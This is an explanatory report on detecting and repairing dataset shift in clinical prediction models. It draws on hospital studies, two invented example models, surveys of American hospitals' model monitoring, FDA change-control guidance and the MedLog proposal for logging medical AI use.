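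The detector, which combined images and outputs, picked up the start of the first COVID-19 wave and, after a delay, its end, though the AUC hardly changed. The pandemic had clearly changed the inputs, because hazy patches in both lungs had been uncommon before March 2020 and fewer people were coming to hospital with other illnesses. Radiologists could see both changes themselves. The test therefore does not show whether the detector would catch a shift like Model B's.

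It also leaves open whether the model had become worse. A steady AUC can hide overprediction, as it did with EuroSCORE. In further tests with artificial shifts, Kore and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, which responds to calibration. The score changed little, but they suspect that the model was already poorly calibrated, which could have hidden a further decline. Another program had extracted the "true" findings from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can also affect such a program.

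Kore and colleagues recommend using an alarm as a reason to test the model again. An alarm can also show that the patients a hospital uses to test the model no longer represent its patients as a whole. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and each month the hospital checks its predictions for 90 men and 10 women. The error rate in this sample will be 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of the hospital's patients, the true error rate will be 18.8%, but the sample will still give 9.2% until somebody notices that the patients have changed.

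These detectors need a lot of images. In one of the artificial shifts, the researchers replaced part of a random sample with images of men. With 500 images, the detector never found a significant difference. With 4,000 chest X-rays, which a small hospital may need months to take, it found one only when they had replaced 40% of the sample. Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. Replacing 5% of the images with images of people aged 18 to 35 was enough to cause an alarm, while for people over 65 it took 30%.

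### Death predictions in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring and repair together, using records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, based on 91 inputs such as laboratory results. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, so no doctor acted on its warnings.

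The detector compared the model's outputs over 14-day periods and did not need patient outcomes. It found differences between age groups, between patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals and those who did not, and between academic and community hospitals. At one hospital it also detected changes in how many patients had blood tests for BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). Around these changes, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no significant shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first lockdown.

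All of these changes could leave traces in the inputs. But the detector did not respond when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, the kind of change that can alter what a given result means. The model may have made little use of troponin, in which case the detector was right not to respond. However, the model's outputs could also have stayed much the same while the risk for patients with given results changed. A detector that ignores outcomes can't distinguish between these possibilities.

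When the detector raised an alarm, the researchers retrained the model on recent patients. Retraining required records of which patients had died, although monitoring did not. Retraining after an alarm gave better results than retraining at fixed intervals, and the best version used the previous 60 days of data.

Subasri and colleagues report an average AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. Since the AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have needed an AUC of 0.56 or less, close to chance. Even among cancer patients, for whom it did relatively badly, its AUC was 0.77. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers measured the model's AUC, sensitivity and similar metrics but not its calibration, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would correct overprediction.

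### A coding change in Boston

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, asked whether developers could use changes in the data to anticipate changes in a model's performance. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Their method plots each year as a point, and the more two years' records differ, the further apart their points are. They also trained a separate model on each year's patients to predict deaths in hospital, and tested each model on patients from all 12 years.

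The years on the map fell into two groups, before and after the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes. The models' performance also divided the years into two groups, which matched those on the map more closely than chance would explain. The effect of the switch was very clear because the codes were among the models' inputs, and it appeared even though the researchers had first sorted the old and new codes into shared categories.

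The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The data cover only 12 years, and any two things that change steadily over a decade will tend to divide into an early and a late group. The database also doesn't give exact dates, so some patients may be in the wrong year. The researchers call the method unsupervised because it doesn't depend on any model's performance, but they had to use the recorded deaths to map changes in P(Y | X).

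### Alarms about harmless changes

A detector can also be too sensitive. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested chest X-ray models that turn each image into 1,024 numbers, which the last layer of the network combines into predictions. They altered these numbers in a way that left every prediction unchanged. A detector that monitored a summary of the numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that monitored the outputs never did.

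They then distorted the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The first detector flagged 97% of the distortions and the output detector flagged 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score would worsen. Both models had performed below the researchers' minimum standard on the undistorted images, and real changes at a hospital may not resemble these distortions. The experiment still shows that an input alarm can occur when no prediction has changed.

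Monitoring the inputs also matters. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated a shift towards patients with additional diseases and another towards images of insufficient quality. Their model did considerably worse in both groups. Hospitals may not routinely record either characteristic, so these shifts may be detectable only from the images themselves.

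### Telling a rarer disease from a new scanner

The Aberdeen software upgrade tripled an AI reader's recall rate, which could have looked like a sudden rise in breast cancer. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method for telling such changes apart without outcomes from the new patients. It works as follows:

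1. Compare the new images and the model's outputs with those from a reference set of earlier patients. If neither differs significantly, stop.
2. If something differs, estimate the new prevalence from the outputs.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
4. Compare the images again. If they no longer differ, the cause is prevalence shift.
5. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. If the outputs differed at first but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

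In Model A's town, the clinic would resample its old records so that only 12% of the children in the sample were ill. If these children looked like the current ones, the clinic would conclude that the disease had become rarer.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, drawing 200 random samples for each shift. Monitoring only inputs or only outputs was not enough. With 1,000 images, the input detectors found fewer than half of the prevalence shifts, while the output detector did much better. But the output detector found fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among X-ray patients and only 25% of changes in the mix of mammography machines. Nearly all the input detectors found at least 80% of those machine changes. Encoders trained on images without diagnoses worked best, probably because their training didn't focus on features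 of one disease.

Using both detectors, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts in 85% of samples of 500 images and 95% of samples of 1,000. It correctly identified changes in equipment or image source 89% of the time with 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations). When both prevalence and the images had changed, it was correct 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

This is the most promising result for a clinic that lacks outcome data, but the researchers created each prevalence shift by resampling the same collection of images, so ill patients looked the same as before, as the method assumes. If a plant's closure removed a distinctive form of lung disease, the images would probably still differ after step 3, and the method could misclassify a change in the disease as a change in equipment or patients. With Model B's error, the method would not get past step 1.

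### Tracking a falling rate

A simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* comes closer to the case of a disappearing cause. The researchers made events steadily rarer and compared a fixed model with several updated as outcomes arrived. By the end, all had about the same discrimination, with an average C-index (the counterpart of the AUC for survival models) of 0.81.

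The unchanged model still spread its risks correctly, with a calibration slope within 0.02 of the ideal value of 1. But its calibration intercept, which is zero when predictions are right on average, moved further from zero at each check. The updated models' intercepts stayed much closer to zero, whichever updating method the researchers used.

They also ran the simulation with a constant event rate, and the updated models had worse calibration than the one that was not updated, presumably because each update responded to chance variation. This supports waiting for an alarm before updating. Vanderbilt University Medical Center likewise describes updating on a fixed schedule as inefficient and sometimes harmful.

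Other researchers favour frequent updates. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues that models should adapt continually to shorten the delay between a change and its correction. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies it tested. Small updates make the two positions easier to reconcile. Recalibration changes only one or two numbers, so chance variation has less effect on it than on full retraining.

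### Choosing a repair

Recalibration with outcomes usually takes the form

new log odds = α + β × old log odds

The simplest version estimates only α and leaves β at 1, which raises or lowers everyone's log odds by the same amount. Full recalibration also estimates β, which can pull high and low risks closer together or push them further apart. Retraining re-estimates the weight of every input. These repairs affect the two invented models differently.

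| Repair | Model A after the closure | Model B after the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Can reduce false alarms, but the risks stay too high | Flags all the children near the plant or none of them |
| New α | Risks are correct | Risks near the plant are still too high |
| New α and β | Risks are correct | Every child has a risk of 10%, which is correct but useless for choosing whom to test |
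| Retraining with the same inputs | Risks are correct, with enough data | The weight of the address falls to zero |

Full recalibration and retraining give the same result for Model B because it has only one input. If the model also used a valid sign, such as a cough, a smaller β would weaken the influence of both the cough and the address. Retraining could remove the address and keep the cough.

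Repairs that change more of the model need data from more patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, compared methods ranging from a new α to full retraining. The researchers chose to update with data from the most recent 2,000 patients. A shorter period might contain too few patients, while a longer one might respond too slowly to changes. If a clinic saw 200 children a month, half of its latest 2,000 records would still come from the polluted period five months after the closure. If prevalence was 20% before the closure and 12% after, it would be 16% in these records, and a model recalibrated to them would overpredict by a third. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test for choosing between repairs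 that accounts for the number of available patients and is designed to avoid overfitting.

Setting a new threshold is quick, as in London, but the clinic has to know what the new threshold should achieve. After the plant closes, Model A flags 1,960 children instead of 2,600. If the staff mistook this drop for a fault and lowered the threshold until the model flagged 2,600 again, at least 520 of the 640 additional flags would be false alarms, because only 120 ill children had been unflagged.

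A clinic also has to check correctly whether a repair has worked. Jaspers and colleagues, who ran the competition on Barrett's oesophagus, cite a 2025 paper by Godau and colleagues that proposes a procedure for handling prevalence shifts in image analysis. They single out three stages at which such a shift matters: recalibrating the model, choosing the rule that turns its scores into decisions, and assessing its performance. The last is easy to overlook. If one image in 101 shows disease, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem but doesn't change with prevalence. For Model A it is 90% both before and after the closure, even though a larger share of its flags are wrong afterwards.

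### Repairing the wrong fault

Swaminathan and colleagues objected to reflexive recalibration, arguing that researchers should find out why a model is miscalibrated before they adjust it. Roschewitz and colleagues similarly warned that correcting for prevalence can drastically worsen calibration if the images, rather than the prevalence, have changed.

In Aberdeen, estimating the prevalence of cancer from a recall rate of 30% gave 22% instead of 0.8%. An automatic correction based on this estimate would multiply every woman's predicted odds of cancer by about 35. A change in image sharpness would thus raise a predicted risk of 1% to 26%, and the hospital's attempt to correct its model would lead to overdiagnosis on a large scale.

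The objection is weaker when the clinic has reliable outcomes. Recalibrating the model to recent patients' outcomes will correct the average predicted risk whatever caused the error, and patients benefit while the investigation continues. It can still leave large errors in particular groups, as it did for patients near the plant. Without outcomes, the correction depends entirely on an assumption about the cause, so the clinic should check that assumption before changing anyone's predicted risk.

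Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, argue that automatic monitoring has limits even when outcomes are known, because hospitals can't correct some shifts until they have enough data from the new conditions. They want hospitals to combine monitoring with staff reports, more stable models, and a team that watches for upcoming changes. Their examples are mostly software updates and new guidelines, but the team could also note when a local plant is due to close.

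### Learning from the model's own diagnoses

Calibration tracking and retraining both assume that the recorded outcomes are independent of the model. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual retraining. They also found that retraining the Toronto model on all patients improved it more than retraining it only on patients whose outcomes it had predicted correctly or only on those it had predicted would die. A model retrained only on the patients it flags may therefore lose accuracy even if every recorded diagnosis is right.

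Wrong diagnoses can also hide the error from the calibration detector. After the closure, 200 of the 2,000 children whom Model B flags are ill. If doctors trust the model enough to record the disease in a third of the healthy children it flags, they add 600 mistaken diagnoses, for a total of 800, or 40% of the children near the plant. Model B predicts exactly this risk, so the detector would find nothing wrong, and retraining on these records would teach the model the old rate again.

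## Surveys and rules: who checks a model after it is installed

Detectors and random samples of outcomes help only if hospitals use them. The best evidence on what American hospitals do comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey. In the survey's 2023 and 2024 information technology supplements, the association asked hospitals whether they had tested predictive models on their own patients.

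### What American hospitals report

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the 2023 survey answers. Their study, published in *Health Affairs*, covered 2,425 acute-care hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of those using models had evaluated them for accuracy with local data, and 44% had done so for bias, meaning differences in error rates between groups of patients.

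The 2024 survey added a question about checks after installation. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 71% of hospitals that used predictive models by then.

| What the hospital had evaluated, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
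| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| "Post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Overall, 82% of hospitals had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy. Most of the difference between this and Nong's 61% probably comes from how the researchers counted. In Chang and colleagues' figures for 2023, 80% of hospitals had checked at least a few models, and 63%, close to Nong's figure, had checked all or most of them. The share that had checked all or most rose to 71% the next year.

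At almost a fifth of hospitals, the survey respondent didn't know whether anyone evaluated or monitored the hospital's models after installation. The respondent is typically the chief information officer, but only 55% of hospitals named a senior executive of that kind among those accountable for evaluating models, and three-quarters named more than one person or group. Respondents may therefore be describing work that others do, or work that each group assumes another is doing.

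### One check or many

A hospital that tested a model once, in the week it was installed, could truthfully report that it had evaluated the model's accuracy. The question about monitoring is more informative, but a single evaluation six months after installation would qualify, and a hospital that only counts its alerts each month could also reasonably answer yes. Neither question covers how often the hospital repeats the check or whether it compares predictions with outcomes.

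The survey suggests sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy measures. Neither changed for Model A when the plant closed, so a hospital could measure both every month and still not notice that a larger share of the model's flags were wrong.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model to predict whether a patient will think about or attempt suicide within 30 days. Davis and colleagues checked it each month by calculating how many patients staff would have to screen to find one who did. The median was 19 in the first year, then jumped to 136 after February 2021, so the positive predictive value fell from about 5% to 0.7%. The centre had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patients, the number was still only 22.

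This probably happened because suicidal behaviour was rarer among the additional patients, so the problem resembles Model A's, although a decision by the hospital caused it. A check in 2020 could not have revealed it.

Nobody verified the hospitals' survey answers. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in response by size, ownership, region and several other characteristics. If hospitals with well-run AI programmes were more willing to answer, weighting can't correct for that, and the true rates of checking would be lower than reported. The questions also concern models that display their results in the electronic health record or a connected app, so the answers may reveal little about programs that read mammograms or X-rays.

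### Who is least likely to check

Some hospitals check their models much less than others. In Chang and colleagues' breakdown, the share of hospitals that monitored their models (apparently all or most of them) was 62% for members of multi-hospital systems, 38% for independent hospitals and 47% for critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. A town that depends on one factory may well have a critical access hospital.

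Nong's team also found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that had developed their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally. AHCJ's *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons the team suggested for not doing so: cost, too little technical capacity, no financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and a belief that it isn't required. The survey didn't establish how common each reason is.

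In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from the company that supplied their electronic records. Davis and colleagues warn that licences may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain such a model, and that poor documentation can make this hard even when it is allowed. A hospital that discovers overprediction may then have to stop using the model or wait for the supplier to update it. Some owners update their models regularly. The National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, for example, revises its surgical risk models twice a year.

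### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including diagnostic software, before they go on sale. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change to its software generally needs a new authorization, which can discourage companies from correcting an outdated model.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way around this. The manufacturer includes a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. In an earlier edition of the guidance, FDA staff set out the three parts of a plan:

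- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each change must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The manufacturer of Model A could plan to recalibrate it whenever the disease became rarer. The company would probably need data from recent patients with known diagnoses to test the new version. But the plan applies only after someone has decided to change the model, and it doesn't require anyone to collect outcomes to find out whether a change is needed. The guidance is also nonbinding, and a manufacturer that never intends to update its software has no reason to write a plan.

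The law behind the guidance, which Congress passed in December 2022, goes slightly further. It allows the FDA to require a plan to include performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Depending on how the FDA used these powers, a company might have to collect outcomes for an updated model, but the powers wouldn't apply to an outdated model that nobody updates.

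The FDA acknowledged this gap in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), noting that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure performance in use, where their data come from, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they use clinical outcomes when updating devices. It also asked about obstacles, incentives and privacy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

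The request does not require anyone to collect outcomes. The FDA described it as a basis for discussion that proposed no policy and set no expectations. Its example of a strategy for managing drift was "detecting changes in input and output". Detecting such changes would help with a software upgrade like the one in Aberdeen, but not with an error like Model B's, which changes neither.

In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. FDA (2026) described several possible ways to monitor these devices after sale, with more monitoring where the risk is greater. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would be a poor trade if the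 monitoring covered only the device's inputs and outputs.

The paper creates no obligations either. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) states that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, and that comments are due by 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing views. Even if the FDA turned the paper into binding rules, they would apply to generative devices, not to conventional models that estimate disease risk.

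Companies seldom study patients' outcomes voluntarily, as far as public records show. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. These figures concern whether a device improves patients' health, which is harder to establish than whether it diagnoses correctly. Some companies may have checked their devices' diagnoses against confirmed ones in old records, or run trials that the search missed. But a test on old records before sale wouldn't show how a device performs years later.

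### A shared log of medical AI

Noori and colleagues, who described how Clalit's monitoring detected the new blood test kit, propose that hospitals record every use of a medical AI model in a common format called MedLog. They modelled it on syslog, the standard format in which computers report events to a central server. Each MedLog record has nine fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, system and an identifier for the event |
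| Model | Name and version, with references to documents about the model and its training data |
| User | The person or program that ran the model |
| Target | Usually the patient |
| Inputs | The data the model received, or a pointer to them |
| Internal artifacts | Intermediate steps and measures of uncertainty (optional) |
| Outputs | The risk, label or text that people see |
| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient, "when feasible" |
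| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

The model field could help with outdated training data, because a hospital could use it to look up which years the data came from. The format also lets the software create a record when the model runs and add a confirmed diagnosis months later under the same identifier. Noori and colleagues want each record to show how strongly the prediction is linked to the outcome, since a doctor may see an alert but act for other reasons.

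But MedLog doesn't require anyone to collect outcomes. A hospital with few resources can start by recording only the header, model and outputs. Those fields would be enough to calculate an alert rate, but not to find an error like Model B's.

The MedLog trials show that a log's usefulness depends on how the hospital collects outcomes. In Ho Chi Minh City, researchers used MedLog to record alerts from a model that warned of worsening tetanus in 15 patients. Clinicians commented on 1,105 of the 3,406 alerts. The clinician who evaluated the alerts had already seen them, which could have influenced the assessments, so the researchers also compared the alerts with the severity recognized by ward staff who had not seen them. Such independent assessments can reveal false alarms. However, the system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the log alone can't show how often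 the model missed a deterioration.

Alarms at the intensive-care unit in Bern may have influenced which outcomes doctors found. The frequency of lactate tests was 74% in the four hours after an alarm for failing circulation, compared with 60% at other times. Noori and colleagues caution that a patient's visible decline could have led to both the alarm and the test. If the alarms did prompt tests, they could have caused verification bias, because a high lactate level is part of the unit's definition of circulatory failure.

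### Cost, staff time and privacy

Collecting outcomes by hand is expensive. Noori and colleagues cite an estimate that manual reporting of quality measures costs American hospitals more than $15.4 billion and takes 785 hours per physician each year. For one such measure, on the treatment of severe sepsis, staff must work through 63 steps for each patient's record.

One answer is to have a language model read the records. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a system that does this for the sepsis measure. They asked it the same questions repeatedly, and on average 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. Agreement was nearly perfect for facts that doctors write down plainly, such as whether a patient had refused treatment. It was lowest for the questions closest to a diagnosis, at 88.4% for whether the patient had severe sepsis and 86.4% for infection. Consistent answers can also be wrong, so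 a hospital would have to check a sample against doctors' judgement before using them as outcome data.

A clinic could also collect fewer outcomes. Suppose a definitive examination takes half an hour of staff time. Examining a random sample of 125 children, which would almost certainly expose Model B's error, would take about 63 hours. If the clinic instead examined every child the model flagged after the closure, it would spend 900 hours on the 1,800 who were healthy. Those examinations would also give it the positive predictive value, so the only extra work would be recording and counting the results. For a clinic that accepts the flags without examining anyone, the sample would require additional staff time, but that clinic also needs it most. Routine statistical tests, which Dolin and colleagues want to make standard, would repeat this work for each model.

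Storage adds to the cost. Noori and colleagues expect a full log to take up gigabytes or even terabytes a day at each hospital. They suggest saving pointers to large files instead of copies, and keeping detailed records only for trials and the period after an update. At other times, hospitals could log a random sample of cases.

The privacy objection is serious because a log would contain patients' identities and medical details and a history of what each doctor did. Noori and colleagues propose that hospitals keep the full records on their own systems, restrict access, and share only anonymous records or summaries. Linking outcomes makes this harder, since a patient's later diagnosis may be in another hospital's files and someone has to match the two. Doctors may also fear that managers will use the log to judge them, so Noori and colleagues want clinicians to have a strong say in how it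 is governed. Manufacturers worry that outsiders could use a large collection of inputs and outputs to copy a model or identify people in its training data. The proposed protections are technical safeguards and contracts that forbid reverse engineering.

Noori and colleagues argue that a hospital would benefit from keeping its own log even if it shared nothing, because the log could help it improve safety and manage its legal liability. But past experience with voluntary reporting is discouraging. A 2009 law brought electronic records to American hospitals, yet in 2015, 96% of hospitals either claimed an exclusion from reporting to specialized public health registries or did not report to them. Noori and colleagues accept that regulators will have to make some reporting mandatory before they can use such logs to detect failures as they happen.
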